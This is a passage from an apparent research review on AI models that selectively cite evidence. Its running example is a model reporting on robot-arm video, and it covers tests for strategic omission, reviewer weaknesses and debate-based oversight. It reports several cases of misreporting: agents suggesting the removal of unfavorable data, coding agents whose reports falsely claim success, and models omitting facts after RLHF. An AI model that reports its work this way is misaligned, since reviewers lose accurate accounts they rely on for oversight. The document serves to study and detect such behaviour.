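- *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps companies compare two versions of a product. In a number of sessions, it recommended removing readings from unfavorable days.

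The last case is the closest to selective citation because the remaining readings are genuine. But the experimenters wanted positive results, and the agent may have been going along with their wishes.

Developers' published honesty tests mainly measure whether models make false statements. The honesty section of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers invented facts in English and other languages, false premises, misstatements about the model's own inputs, and a benchmark called MASK. None of its headings concerns selective reporting. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card, MASK measures whether pressure can make a model assert something it believes is false, and Mythos Preview was honest 95.4% of the time. A model could score 100% on this test and still show a reviewer only the clips of successful grasps. OpenAI's earlier system card for o1 did cover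 omission, and Lang and colleagues cite it as showing that the model sometimes knowingly left out important information.

### Innocent reasons for a missing clip

A reporting model may leave out a zone entry because it never saw the entry. If it looks at 64 evenly spaced frames from the two-hour recording, one every 112.5 seconds, it samples at most 64 of the 720 segments. If the three zone entries fall at random, it misses all of them about 76% of the time, and would then report "never" without omitting anything it saw.

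Sparse sampling does not explain the grasp clips, though, because it misses successes and failures at the same rate. The sample would include about five attempts, two of them successful. Only about one in 1,500 random sets of ten attempts from this recording would contain nine or more successes.

A model could leave out contradicting clips because its search was one-sided. If it searches the video for "the arm picks up an object", it will mostly find successes, and it may stop once it has enough clips. It has then left out the failures unintentionally.

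Models also leave most things out of their reports simply to keep them short. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. The agents' reports mentioned about one action in eleven, whether or not a person later had to correct the work. This looks more like summarizing than hiding, although the steady rate does not show that the agents omitted good and bad actions equally.

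### Timestamps that do not depend on the footage

A model can also give a plausible timestamp without finding the event. In *Accuracy Is Not Evidence*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models when a described event happens in a video, and counted an answer as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the annotated interval was at least 0.5. When they replaced every frame with black, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B still gave an interval for 12% of the questions. After fine-tuning on 2,400 annotated timestamps, it gave one for 78%. Always answering "the first ten seconds" reached two thirds of the original model's accuracy.

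To measure how much a correct answer depends on the relevant frames, Jin and colleagues keep the answer fixed and edit the video:

1. Record the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotated interval.
2. Black out the frames inside that interval and record how far the value drops. Call this drop $d_E$.
3. Black out the same number of frames elsewhere in the original video and record the drop again, averaged over three random choices. Call this $d_O$.
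4. Subtract to get $\psi = d_E - d_O$.

The edit in step 3 is a placebo that distinguishes a model that needs the event's frames from one that loses confidence whenever part of the video goes black. The study's main measure, $\Gamma$, is the average change in $\psi$ that training produces on questions the model answers correctly both before and after training. It is measured in nats per token, and a drop of one nat means that the probability of each piece of the answer falls by a factor of about 2.7. Two training runs of the same method can differ by chance, so the study treats a $\Gamma$ within 0.23 of zero as no effect.

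| Training, starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Change in accuracy (points) | $\Gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on annotated timestamps | +9.4 | −0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning on IoU | +13.6 | 0.00 |
| TimeZero | +19.8 | −0.08 |
| Time-R1 | +12.2 | +0.02 |
| VideoChat-R1 | +20.1 | +0.05 |
| Training with the placebo comparison | +4.4 | +1.63 |

TimeZero, Time-R1 and VideoChat-R1 are public models that other groups trained with IoU rewards. All five accuracy-trained models in the table improved on the original, but none depended more on the event's frames. This fits the EG-VQA result that rewards for correct answers barely improve the evidence a model cites.

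The models do use the video. The original model's accuracy was 69% lower when the event was blacked out than under the placebo edit. When Jin and colleagues moved the event to another part of the video, the three public models followed it 15 to 21 points more often than the original did. But the rise in accuracy is not evidence that a model relies more on what it cites.

The last row of the table shows that training can change this. Rewarding a model only for losing confidence when the event disappears taught it to lose confidence after any edit. Jin and colleagues therefore also rewarded it for reacting more to the event's removal than to the placebo, and penalized large reactions to the placebo. The resulting model's accuracy fell from 52.3% to 8.7% when the event was blacked out, often because it declined to answer. This method alone improved accuracy less than ordinary fine-tuning did,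 but adding it to reinforcement learning on IoU preserved the accuracy gain and raised $\Gamma$ to about 0.9.

Even a correct pointer is therefore weak evidence that the model examined the footage. A model that can point to an event correctly without finding it in the footage could also miss the zone entries entirely.

### Telling strategy from carelessness

None of these studies shows a model strategically omitting clips from a video. Only Jin and colleagues worked with video, and they tested how models locate one event, not what models leave out of a report. The text studies show misleading reports and, in the shop experiment, a clear effect of the reward, but they mostly do not establish why a particular fact is missing.

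*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) separates behavioral deception, in which a model's output misleads, from strategic deception, which requires that the model is pursuing a goal. Citing clips selectively can be either, and telling them apart requires further tests of the model.

One test is to open a new session with the same footage and ask for every segment in which the arm crosses the boundary, without mentioning the earlier claim. If the model lists all three, it is able to find them, but it may not have found them earlier, since a direct question prompts a new search. A record of the frames it viewed while preparing the report would help show whether it had. If the model lists none, it may have failed to see them or may still be concealing them.

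Liang and colleagues used a similar idea to measure beliefs. They asked the model the question separately in multiple-choice form and took the probability of its answer as its belief. They calculated one minus the absolute correlation between these beliefs and the model's claims to customers. The result is near 0 when claims track beliefs and near 1 when they are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after RLHF, which suggests that the model had stopped reporting the facts faithfully, though it had mostly not become confused about them.

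The direction of the omissions is also evidence of why a model makes them. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with records of their work and found nine reports that the records contradicted. All nine reported success. If errors were equally likely in both directions, all nine would favor success only once in 512 times. One report left out four declines in performance that the agent itself had recorded, which is hard to explain as an oversight. But in several others, the agent said its code worked when it had never run the final version, so carelessness can also lead to false claims of success.

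The most informative test varies what the model would gain by leaving clips out. A tester could give the same recording to many copies of the model, tell half of them that the reviewer will watch twelve clips and the other half that the reviewer will watch everything, and count the zone entries each group cites. If the group expecting a full viewing cites many more, sparse sampling cannot explain the omissions. The tester could also ask some copies to defend a 90% success rate and others a 40% rate, then check whether the first group leaves out failures and the second leaves out successes.

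A tester can also change the evidence itself. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes a test of this kind for AI systems that run machine-learning experiments. The test gives the candidates with the best validation scores the worst test scores, and those with the worst validation scores the best test scores. This exposes a system that uses test results to choose what to report. For the robot arm, a tester could edit the video so that each success becomes a failure and each failure a success. A model that places its pointers without looking at the video would cite the same times, while one that selects successes would cite the times of the new successes.

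The explanations lead to different expectations about the missing zone entries and failed grasps:

| Reason for the omission | Model lists them when asked neutrally | Omissions favor the claim | Model cites more of them if the reviewer will see everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse frames | Rarely | No | No |
| Pointers that do not depend on the footage | Rarely | No | No |
| Brevity | Yes | No | No |
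| One-sided search | Often | Yes | No |
| Fixed habit learned from approval | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Strategy | Yes, unless it hides them again | Yes | Yes |

A fixed habit of leaving out contradicting clips is hard to identify because it may persist whatever the model believes about its reviewer. Testing for it requires comparing versions of the model trained with different rewards, as Liang and colleagues did. An outside reviewer usually cannot make that comparison.

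Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. This type of detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on Wen and colleagues' own RLHF-trained model, it did little better than chance at recognizing incorrect programs. The detector looks for signs that the model represents something as wrong, and a model that has only learned which outputs win approval may not produce those signs.

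## How human and model reviewers respond to selected evidence

An ideal reviewer who knew that a model had picked clips to support its claim would give them little weight. Experiments suggest that real reviewers are less careful. Most of these experiments use text or short videos, and some keep the contradicting evidence in view, so they only partly match the robot-arm reviewer's situation.

### Accepting what true fragments suggest

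Hu and colleagues gave 14 language models short series of truthful social media posts about public events. The posts suggested a rumor but did not prove it. Each model first interpreted the posts without knowing the rumor, then saw the rumor and judged whether the posts supported it. Each model did this five times for each of 1,090 rumors.

Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumors more than 65% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest rate, 91.5%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the lowest, 42.4%. All 14 are older than the leading models of late 2026, which may do better. Some of the rumors were unverified rather than false, so accepting one was a misreading of the evidence but not necessarily a factual error.

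Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help on the one event where Hu and colleagues tried it. Acceptance rose from 67.8% to 70.9% in one model and from 74.9% to 81.7% in another.

Combining several model judgments did not solve the problem either. When at least three of the five runs had to accept a rumor, the acceptance rate was still 59.6% to 75.0%, depending on the model family. In another test, an additional model read the posts and all five initial reports before giving a final verdict. It accepted 57.7% to 69.5% of the rumors.

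All of these reviewers had read the same posts. If five people watched the same twelve clips of the robot arm, their agreement would similarly be weak evidence about the other 708 segments. Their agreement could still look like confirmation, because people tend to mistake repetition by one source for wide agreement, according to earlier research that Hu and colleagues cite.

A clip may sway a reviewer strongly because it is good evidence, so its influence alone doesn't show that it is misleading. Hu and colleagues measured how strongly each post, shown alone, moved a model toward believing a rumor. Removing the most influential post reversed the model's acceptance of the rumor in 15.5% of cases, compared with 4.8% for a random post. But individual posts had similarly uneven effects when the researchers built cases in which the posts did establish the conclusion.

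### Judging an answer without its source

A reviewer who sees only a report, or a report and a few clips, can miss an omission that would be obvious from the full recording. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give an example from text. A user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not include the cost, although one gave a range of prices per square foot. A model judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three separate attempts, but it caught the error once it could read the passages.

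Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho measured this effect on 166 answers. They divided the questions into those that require every correct item and those that require any one correct item. Recall here is the share of human-marked errors that the judge found.

| Type of question | Recall without the source | Gain from seeing the source |
|---|---|---|
| Demands a complete answer | 0.534 | +0.389 |
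| Any one answer will do | 0.705 | +0.251 |

This is consistent with the robot-arm report, where a claim about every segment or attempt depends on what the reviewer has not seen. But the difference between the two gains could be due to chance (p = 0.052), and Kumar and colleagues call the result underpowered. Their finding that judges need the source has stronger support.

A more capable model did not make up for the missing source. Kumar and colleagues had three models judge whether a document supported each of 1,100 claims, once with the document and once without it. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a model flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone. Guessing gives 50%. The most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the document all three scored between 56.5% and 58.7%. With the document, they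 scored between 77.5% and 79.5%.

Judges without the source also report errors that aren't there. When one of the models checked summaries of news articles, it flagged 80% of the correct sentences as errors without the articles and 31% with them. In a separate test, the judge made an average of 7.5 false complaints per error-free answer with the right source, 12.4 with no source, and 20.9 with an unrelated source of similar length. Irrelevant clips might likewise lead a reviewer to raise more unfounded objections.

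A small selection of evidence can be enough if whoever chooses it is not trying to persuade the reviewer. Kumar and colleagues showed a judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. The judge found nearly as many errors as it did with the full text, with a recall of 0.908 compared with 0.927. The sentences were chosen for relevance, so they could include ones that contradicted the claim. A similar search of the robot-arm recording for moments near the forbidden zone would probably find the three entries. However, 11% of that recording is 79 segments, and the reviewer can watch only twelve.

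Noticing that evidence is missing is a separate skill. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) removed words, phrases or sentences from the evidence for a claim and asked people whether enough remained to judge it. It then tested whether three fact-checking models recognized the cases with too little evidence. They recognized 63% of these cases when a date was missing, but only 21% when an adverb or similar modifier was missing. Those models are now old, and training on examples with missing evidence improved them considerably. When a claim contains a date, a reviewer can see that the evidence lacks one, but the ten grasp clips in the robot-arm report leave no such visible gap.

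### Overlooking a contradiction in plain view

Some model judges pick a side even when they see evidence for both, so showing a reviewer the missing evidence may not be enough. Xu (2026) tested this in *Cherry-pick Override* with fact-checking questions, where the judge could answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. The dataset's correct label was "conflicting" for 150 of the claims. The judges saw all the evidence that annotators had collected.

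| Judge | Answered "conflicting" on the 150 conflicting claims (%) | Picked one side on those claims (%) | Correct on 100 one-sided claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 61.3 | 29.3 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.3 | 30.0 | 87.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 72.0 | 21.3 | 68.0 |

One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a caveat about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models judged the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 0.96.

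The judges could often detect the conflict. Xu showed them the same evidence in a new session and asked only whether it contained material support for both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. The question did not work reliably for the other two models, so Xu draws no conclusion about them. However, asking directly may have prompted the models to detect the conflict.

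These results depend on the dataset's labels, which Xu did not independently confirm. The robot-arm reviewer would also have an easier decision about the "never" claim, because a single zone entry refutes it, whereas many of the claims in this test were partly true. To judge the success rate, the reviewer would have to weigh successes against failures, which is closer to what these judges did badly.

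On-screen text can also lead a model to give an answer that contradicts the footage. *VisualTrust* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven video models on 5,063 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three versions of the same video: one with no added caption, one with an accurate caption and one with a caption that changed a single fact. Every version still showed the footage needed to answer correctly.

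| Added caption | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 90.1 |
| Accurate | 98.5 |
| Misleading | 51.9 |

When models were shown a misleading caption, 42.8% of the answers that were correct without a caption changed to the caption's false answer, and only 0.6% changed to another wrong answer. Larger models did only slightly better. The smallest Qwen3.5 model tested switched to the false answer 47.5% of the time, and the largest 45.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, 23.4%.

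Zhu and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether a model reviewer can reliably check a clip against its description by opening it. If footage of a dropped object included the caption "successful grasp", the model might believe the caption. The experiment does not show whether descriptions outside the footage, as they normally are in a report, would have the same effect. It also did not test selective citation, since nothing was missing from the videos.

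### Video models and people as reviewers

Some video models give high scores to almost any answer. In *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) had models score answers about short videos from 1 to 5. They compared these scores with those of text-only models that debated each answer and had access to a correct reference answer. Video-LLaVA's average scores were close to 4 in nearly every category, whichever model had written the answers. GPT-4o was much stricter, with averages between 1.77 and 2.48 for one weak model's answers, and its scores agreed best with the reference-based scores.

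Liu and Zhang also had GPT-4o make a final decision from the scores of several video judges, but this did not reliably improve accuracy when the group included weak judges. Training Video-LLaVA to understand videos better was not enough either. These models are well behind current ones, and the videos averaged only 22 seconds. Still, if a reviewer gives nearly every answer a 4, a reporting model can get that score without selecting its clips carefully.

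Camera angle alone can change people's judgment. In experiments by the psychologist G. Daniel Lassiter and others, participants watched recordings of the same confessions filmed from different angles. They tended to consider a confession more voluntary when the camera showed mainly the suspect than when it showed the suspect and the interrogator equally. The view of mainly the suspect left out much of what the interrogator was doing. A close-up of the robot's gripper could similarly leave out the edge of the forbidden zone.

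These viewers saw a whole interrogation from one angle, whereas the robot-arm reviewer sees a few moments from two hours of video. The study by Wen and colleagues, described earlier, is closer to the reviewer's situation in that respect, because some of the arguments its evaluators read relied on cherry-picked passages.

### Warning the reviewer

Warning a reviewer that the model chose the clips to support its claim can make the reviewer more cautious, but not necessarily better at telling true reports from false ones.

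Suppose a reviewer receives 100 reports, half of them true, and the clips in the true and false reports look equally convincing. Without a warning, the reviewer accepts 90% of the reports and makes 50 errors, accepting 45 false reports and rejecting five true ones. With a warning, the reviewer accepts only 40% but still makes 50 errors, accepting 20 false reports and rejecting 30 true ones.

If two thirds of the reports were false, the same warning would cut errors from about 63 to 47, even though the reviewer would be no better at telling true reports from false ones. The warning may also be worthwhile if accepting a false report does much more harm than rejecting a true one, for example if the arm will soon work near people.

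The best available test of a warning comes from Hu and colleagues, who built a monitor that checks whether evidence supports a claim. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads each post and decides whether it would establish the claim if accurate, merely makes the claim plausible, counts against it or has no bearing on it.
2. The monitor counts the posts that favor the claim, subtracts those that count against it, and divides by half the total number of posts, rounded up. It limits the result to between 0 and 1.
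3. If the result is at least 0.5 and no single post establishes the claim, the monitor raises an alarm.
4. The reviewer then sees a warning that the posts are truthful but do not establish the claim, with advice to answer "uncertain" in such cases.

Hu and colleagues tested four models on 158 rumors and 80 true claims. They counted a decision as correct if the model accepted a true claim or declined to accept a rumor. With the monitor, accuracy rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points across the models and two versions of the material. However, the models could answer "uncertain" only in that condition, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the warning itself.

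The mix of claims also favors reviewers who reject often. A reviewer who rejected all 158 rumors and all 80 true claims would be 66.4% accurate. With the monitor, the four models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% on material with fictional names, and each scored lower on material with real names. The best result was therefore only about ten points above rejecting everything.

Many true claims probably received warnings, because the monitor found a post that established the claim in only 38.8% of the true cases. Up to 61.2% could therefore have triggered a warning. The accuracy score combines true claims and rumors, so it does not show how often the models rejected a true claim after a warning and how often they correctly declined to accept a rumor.

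This monitor would be even less suitable for the robot-arm report. No single clip can establish a rate or a "never", so clips that all favored the claims would trigger the monitor whether the report was honest or false.

More detailed instructions can substantially change a reviewer's behavior. For the results above, Xu told the judges when to answer "conflicting", warned them not to reduce mixed evidence to one side, and gave them three worked examples. With these instructions, the judges picked a side on 21.3% to 48.0% of the conflicting claims. When the instructions only named the four possible answers, the judges picked a side on 59.3% to 64.4% of them.

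It is unclear whether this improvement came with more false "conflicting" verdicts on one-sided evidence. Xu reports in one place that the detailed instructions led to fewer of these verdicts, and in another that the neutral wording did.

In another experiment by Xu, a panel of three models decided each claim by majority vote and picked a side on 18.7% of the conflicting claims. When the panel instead answered "conflicting" if any member did, that figure fell to 10.0%, but accuracy on one-sided claims fell from 78% to 67%.

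Caution does less harm when it responds to a specific contradiction. Zhu and colleagues built a system in which one model looks for conflicts between parts of a video, such as its captions and its footage. If it finds one, a second step selects material to hide, and a model that has not seen the earlier discussion answers from what remains. On 500 videos with misleading captions, the system raised the accuracy of three commercial models from 47.2–64.0% to 81.8–85.2%. Their accuracy on videos without added captions did not fall.

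The system can do this because the video includes footage that contradicts the caption. In the robot-arm case, that footage is outside the twelve clips, so the reviewer would need a way to find it.

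## Opponent models that cite counter-segments: the protocol and its theory

An opponent model can do that searching for the reviewer, because its reward encourages it to look for segments the reporting model left out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models by having two of them debate, with a human judge deciding which one earns the reward.

### How the exchange works

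Applied to a report on a recording, the method has six steps:

1. The reporting model commits to claims that evidence can refute, such as "54 of 60 grasps succeeded" and "the arm never entered the zone", and cites its clips.
2. The opponent model searches the whole video and cites counter-segments, stating what each one shows and which claim it contradicts.
3. The reporting model replies. It either concedes an objection and corrects the report, or disputes the objection, if necessary with more clips.
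4. The reviewer opens the segments that the two models still disagree about, up to the clip budget.
5. The reviewer decides whether each claim stands.
6. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, for example one point each way. Games with this property are called *zero-sum*.

The reporting model has to commit before it sees any objection. In a small experiment with sparsely revealed images, Irving and colleagues found that a liar did much better when it could adapt its story.

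The reviewer also has to open the segments in the original recording, because a model could alter a copy. Irving and colleagues point out that debaters can't usefully argue about the result of a coin flip if nobody ever reveals it.

The two models can settle many objections without the reviewer watching a clip. Suppose the opponent cites segment 412 as showing the arm in the zone, and the reporting model has also detected the arm there. If the reporting model disputes the objection, the reviewer will open the segment and see the arm, so conceding is the better strategy. The clip budget then only has to cover real disagreements.

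The rewards matter mostly during training. If false reports reliably lose, the reporting model should learn to stop making them, and Irving and colleagues suggest that users could then rely on its answers without running the debate each time. People would not have to judge every training debate, because a reward model trained on their verdicts could judge most of them. All of this assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds as an empirical question for each setting. For video, the answer depends heavily on the kind of claim.

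### What one rebuttal adds

Irving and colleagues explain the value of an opponent with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much work they take. Let $q$ be a question and let $H$ be a judge with limited time who answers yes or no. A judge working alone can answer only questions that are quick to solve. If a model may supply evidence $x$, the judge can also confirm every "yes" for which

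$$\exists x\; H(q, x),$$

which means that some piece of evidence would make the judge accept. This corresponds to the class *NP*, the problems for which a "yes" has a proof that is quick to check, even if the proof is hard to find. Existence claims about a video are like this. Finding one successful grasp might take two hours, but checking it takes ten seconds.

If an opponent may answer with evidence $y$ of its own, the condition becomes

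$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y).$$

Now some evidence $x$ must make the judge accept no matter how the opponent replies. This corresponds to the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of problem classes in which each level adds one more turn for a side to respond. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing the best vacation destination. If the first debater says Alaska and there is a better place, the other debater can name it and win, so the first debater has to start with the best one.

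The claim "the arm's fastest successful grasp is in segment 212" has the same structure. The clip proves that the robot arm once grasped an object at that speed, but the only evidence that this grasp was the fastest is an opponent's failure to find a faster one.

The claim that the arm never entered the zone needs no supporting clip and stands unless the opponent has a good reply. In the actual recording, the arm entered three times, so the opponent can cite any of those entries, and the reviewer rejects the claim after watching one ten-second segment. If the claim were true and the opponent capable, the reviewer could accept it without watching any video, because the opponent would have cited an entry if there were one.

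Each further round of replies adds a level to the ladder. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, debate reaches *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues stress that this is an analogy, since the proof assumes debaters who play perfectly with unlimited computing power.

The classes also fit a two-hour recording loosely, because a computer could easily go through 720 segments and the scarce resource is the reviewer's attention. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures that attention directly by counting the bits of the input and the debate that a judge has to read. It shows that $\log_2 s + 3$ bits are enough for a computation made of $s$ simple logical steps, called gates. One debater writes down the value of every gate.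 The other names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the name of that gate, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits, then its claimed output and its two inputs.

For 1,024 gates, that comes to 13 bits, ten of which only tell the judge where to look. The judge can't do much better, because answering a question that depends on all $n$ bits of the input requires reading at least $\log_2 n$ bits. These debaters are also all-powerful, so the result describes how little a judge could read and still decide correctly, given an opponent that never misses an error.

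### Debaters who can only reveal facts

One clip settles the dispute about the zone. Kovařík and Carey's feature debates show what happens when no single feature is decisive. Two debaters each give an answer between 0 and 1, then take turns revealing $N$ true features of the world each. The judge forms an estimate from these features, and the debater whose answer is closer to the estimate wins. Kovařík and Carey exclude lies about individual features because, they argue, an opponent could point one out and the judge could check it.

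If the answer depends on at most $N$ features, the debate favors the truth, because either debater can reveal all of them without the other's help. If the reviewer splits twelve clips equally between the debaters, $N$ is 6, so the guarantee covers questions that six clips can settle.

The guarantee no longer holds if there is one more relevant feature than that. In the worst case the outcome can be completely wrong, and for some questions the average error is one half. One such question is whether an odd number of grasps succeeded, when success and failure are equally likely. If the reviewer hasn't seen one of the attempts, the answer is still fifty-fifty, however many others they have watched.

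The claim that the arm stayed out of the zone depends on all 720 segments. Suppose the claim is true and the honest debater reveals six clear segments. The opponent has no entry to show, so it reveals six more clear segments. In Kovařík and Carey's example, the judge starts out thinking that each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A judge who started out thinking each segment was equally likely to show an entry or not would remain almost certain that the arm entered the zone somewhere in the other 708.

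The same claim caused no trouble in the exchange described earlier, but it is a problem in a feature debate because the judge takes the revealed features at face value and so learns nothing from the opponent's failure to show an entry. A reviewer therefore needs an explicit rule, such as accepting "never" unless the opponent produces an entry. Kovařík and Carey recommend extending their model in this direction, so that debaters can commit to high-level claims that the other side can refute.

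A dishonest debater can also stall. Kovařík and Carey construct questions in which one feature raises an unlikely problem and another supplies an equally unlikely fix. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's estimate drops to zero, and the honest debater must use a turn to reveal the fix. In a harsher version, the fix requires several features.

For example, an opponent attacking a true "never" claim might cite a segment where the camera angle makes the arm seem to be over the line. If the reporting model needs three clips to show that the arm was in front of the line, the objection and reply use four clips. Three such objections use up the reviewer's budget. One remedy is to count all four clips against the opponent's half of the budget when its objection fails, which leaves it too few for another such objection.

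Kovařík and Carey also derive that when two skilled debaters give different answers, the one who argues second gains an advantage equal to the difference between the answers. A reviewer can therefore run the exchange again in reverse order and distrust the result if the verdict changes.

### Five clips against five

For claims about rates, letting each side show its best clips can fail completely. Suppose the reviewer watches five clips from each model. The model arguing for a high success rate shows five successes, and the model arguing for a low one shows five failures. The actual recording has 24 successes and 36 failures. If the arm had succeeded in 54 of the 60 attempts, there would still be six failures, so the reviewer could still be shown five successes and five failures.

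Kovařík and Carey's formula for independent evidence shows how far off a judge could be. It works with *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds in favor of an answer, because independent pieces of evidence then simply add up. After each debater has revealed its $N$ strongest pieces, the judge's log-odds are

$$p_0 + \text{Ev}^{\uparrow}_N - \text{Ev}^{\downarrow}_N,$$

where $p_0$ is the starting value, $\text{Ev}^{\uparrow}_N$ is the total weight of the pieces in favor and $\text{Ev}^{\downarrow}_N$ is the total weight of the pieces against.

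The two candidate success rates are again 90% and 40%, at even odds, so $p_0 = 0$. On this scale, each success adds 0.81 in favor of the higher rate and each failure subtracts 1.79. Five successes and five failures therefore give −4.9, or odds of about 135 to 1 in favor of the lower rate.

| | 24 of 60 succeed | 54 of 60 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Clips the judge sees | 5 successes, 5 failures | 5 successes, 5 failures |
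| Log-odds for the 90% rate, from those clips | −4.9 | −4.9 |
| Log-odds for the 90% rate, from all 60 attempts | −45.0 | +33.0 |
| Evidence the judge does not see | −40.1 | +37.9 |

The judge sees the same ten clips and reaches the same verdict in both cases, so it is right in the first only by luck. The last row gives the difference between the evidence each debater has left to show, which Kovařík and Carey identify as the source of error.

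A more careful reviewer would know that each side picked its best clips and would not update, because any recording of 60 attempts with 5 to 55 successes could produce this exchange. Reversing the order would not reveal the problem, because independent evidence adds up to the same total in any order.

Giving the opponent two more clips would help, but only to a limited extent. Seven failures refute the claim that 54 of 60 grasps succeeded, provided the reviewer knows there were 60 attempts. But the opponent could show seven failures whether 53 grasps succeeded or far fewer, so the reviewer would not learn how wrong the claim was. The method also scales badly, since the opponent would need to show 61 failures to refute "nine in ten" for 600 attempts.

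### Halving the recording

An opponent can challenge a rate with a single clip if the reporting model first breaks its total into parts. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the number of primes below a very large number. One debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which also fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false too, and the other debater identifies a false one. The first debater then splits that half in the same way, and the process repeats until the dispute concerns a single number. The judge does some addition and subtraction along the way, then checks whether that number is prime.

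For the robot arm, number the grasp attempts from 1 to 60 in the order in which they happen. The reporting model claims 54 successes and has to say how many fall in each half. The opponent, which has seen the whole video, chooses a half in which the count is false. One possible exchange runs as follows:

| Halvings so far | Attempts in dispute | Successes claimed | Actual successes |
|---|---|---|---|
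| 0 | 1–60 | 54 | 24 |
| 1 | 1–30 | 27 | 12 |
| 2 | 1–15 | 14 | 6 |
| 3 | 1–8 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 1–4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 3–4 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The reviewer does not know the values in the last column. They check that the claimed counts add up at each step, then open the segment containing attempt 4 and see the arm fail.

A reporting model that gives a false total can give true counts for some of the parts, but not for all of them. If the arm had succeeded 54 times, the model could give the true count at every step, and the last clip would confirm it whichever half the opponent chose each time. The reviewer opens one clip whether the total is true or false. That clip is evidence about all 60 attempts because an opponent who knew the recording chose where to look.

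This version assumes that the two models agree on where the 60 attempts are. If the reporting model might leave some out, it can instead divide the recording by time and state how many attempts and successes each stretch contains. Ten halvings then narrow 720 segments to one. The model could also list all the counts in a timeline at the start, so that the opponent can go straight to a false entry.

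Halving works well for counts because the counts for the two halves add up to the total. Irving and colleagues are unsure whether it gives the right outcome when a judge has to combine evidence in less regular ways. A claim that the arm "generally moved carefully", for instance, does not split into two halves that add up to the whole. They also note that debaters can only use this method on parts that people can understand, and stretches of time are easier to understand than a category like "attempts with a partly hidden object".

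A debater can use a vague definition to defend a false count. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a small debate about primes in *Writeup*, an account of research at OpenAI in 2019. A dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to the numbers up to 10, and then to a claim that two primes lie "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the claim is true, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it does not, only 7 is left, and the claim is false.

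The honest debater wins by asking which meaning the other intended. Barnes and colleagues put this question to a copy of the debater from the moment it made the claim, so that it can't adapt its answer to a later challenge. They call this cross-examination. In the robot arm case, the word "success" is also ambiguous. If the last clip shows the arm lifting an object and dropping it, the reporting model could say that lifting was enough. The opponent should therefore settle the definition before the halving begins.

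### Claims with room for error

When a claim is an exact count, an opponent can win against an honest model that reports 25 successes instead of 24 as surely as it would against a claim of 54. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) design a protocol that rewards claims with some margin for error and also helps an opponent that can't tell where the error is.

Their example is a claim that holds if most of the published papers on a question support it. A debater says that two thirds do. If the claim is actually false, at most half of them do, so at least one sixth of all the papers carry a false label. A paper drawn at random from those labeled as supporting it then has a false label with probability

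$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

The opponent can find an error by checking a few random papers. If the debater had instead said that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one false label would overturn it, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the protocol, the opponent can win against such a claim by showing that it is too sensitive to small errors.

Suppose the reporting model claims only that at least half of the grasps succeed, and labels 54 of the 60 as successes. The claim is still true even if up to 24 of those labels are honest mistakes. If the claim is false, at least 25 of the 54 labels are wrong, so a label drawn at random has at least a 46% chance of being wrong. In the actual recording, 30 are wrong, so the opponent would find a false label 56% of the time with one random draw and about 99% of the time with five.

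When an argument has several levels, these chances multiply. With a chance of one in four at each of three levels, a single attempt reaches an error one time in 64, so the debate has to be run many times. Checking every branch would still take far more work, because three levels that each split into 99 parts have almost a million endpoints. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only query human judgments and has no information about how people reach them.

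### Competing informants

The disclosure argument discussed earlier needed only one seller, but it relied on a very skeptical buyer. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, the economists Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examine whether competition between informants trying to influence a decision can replace that skepticism.

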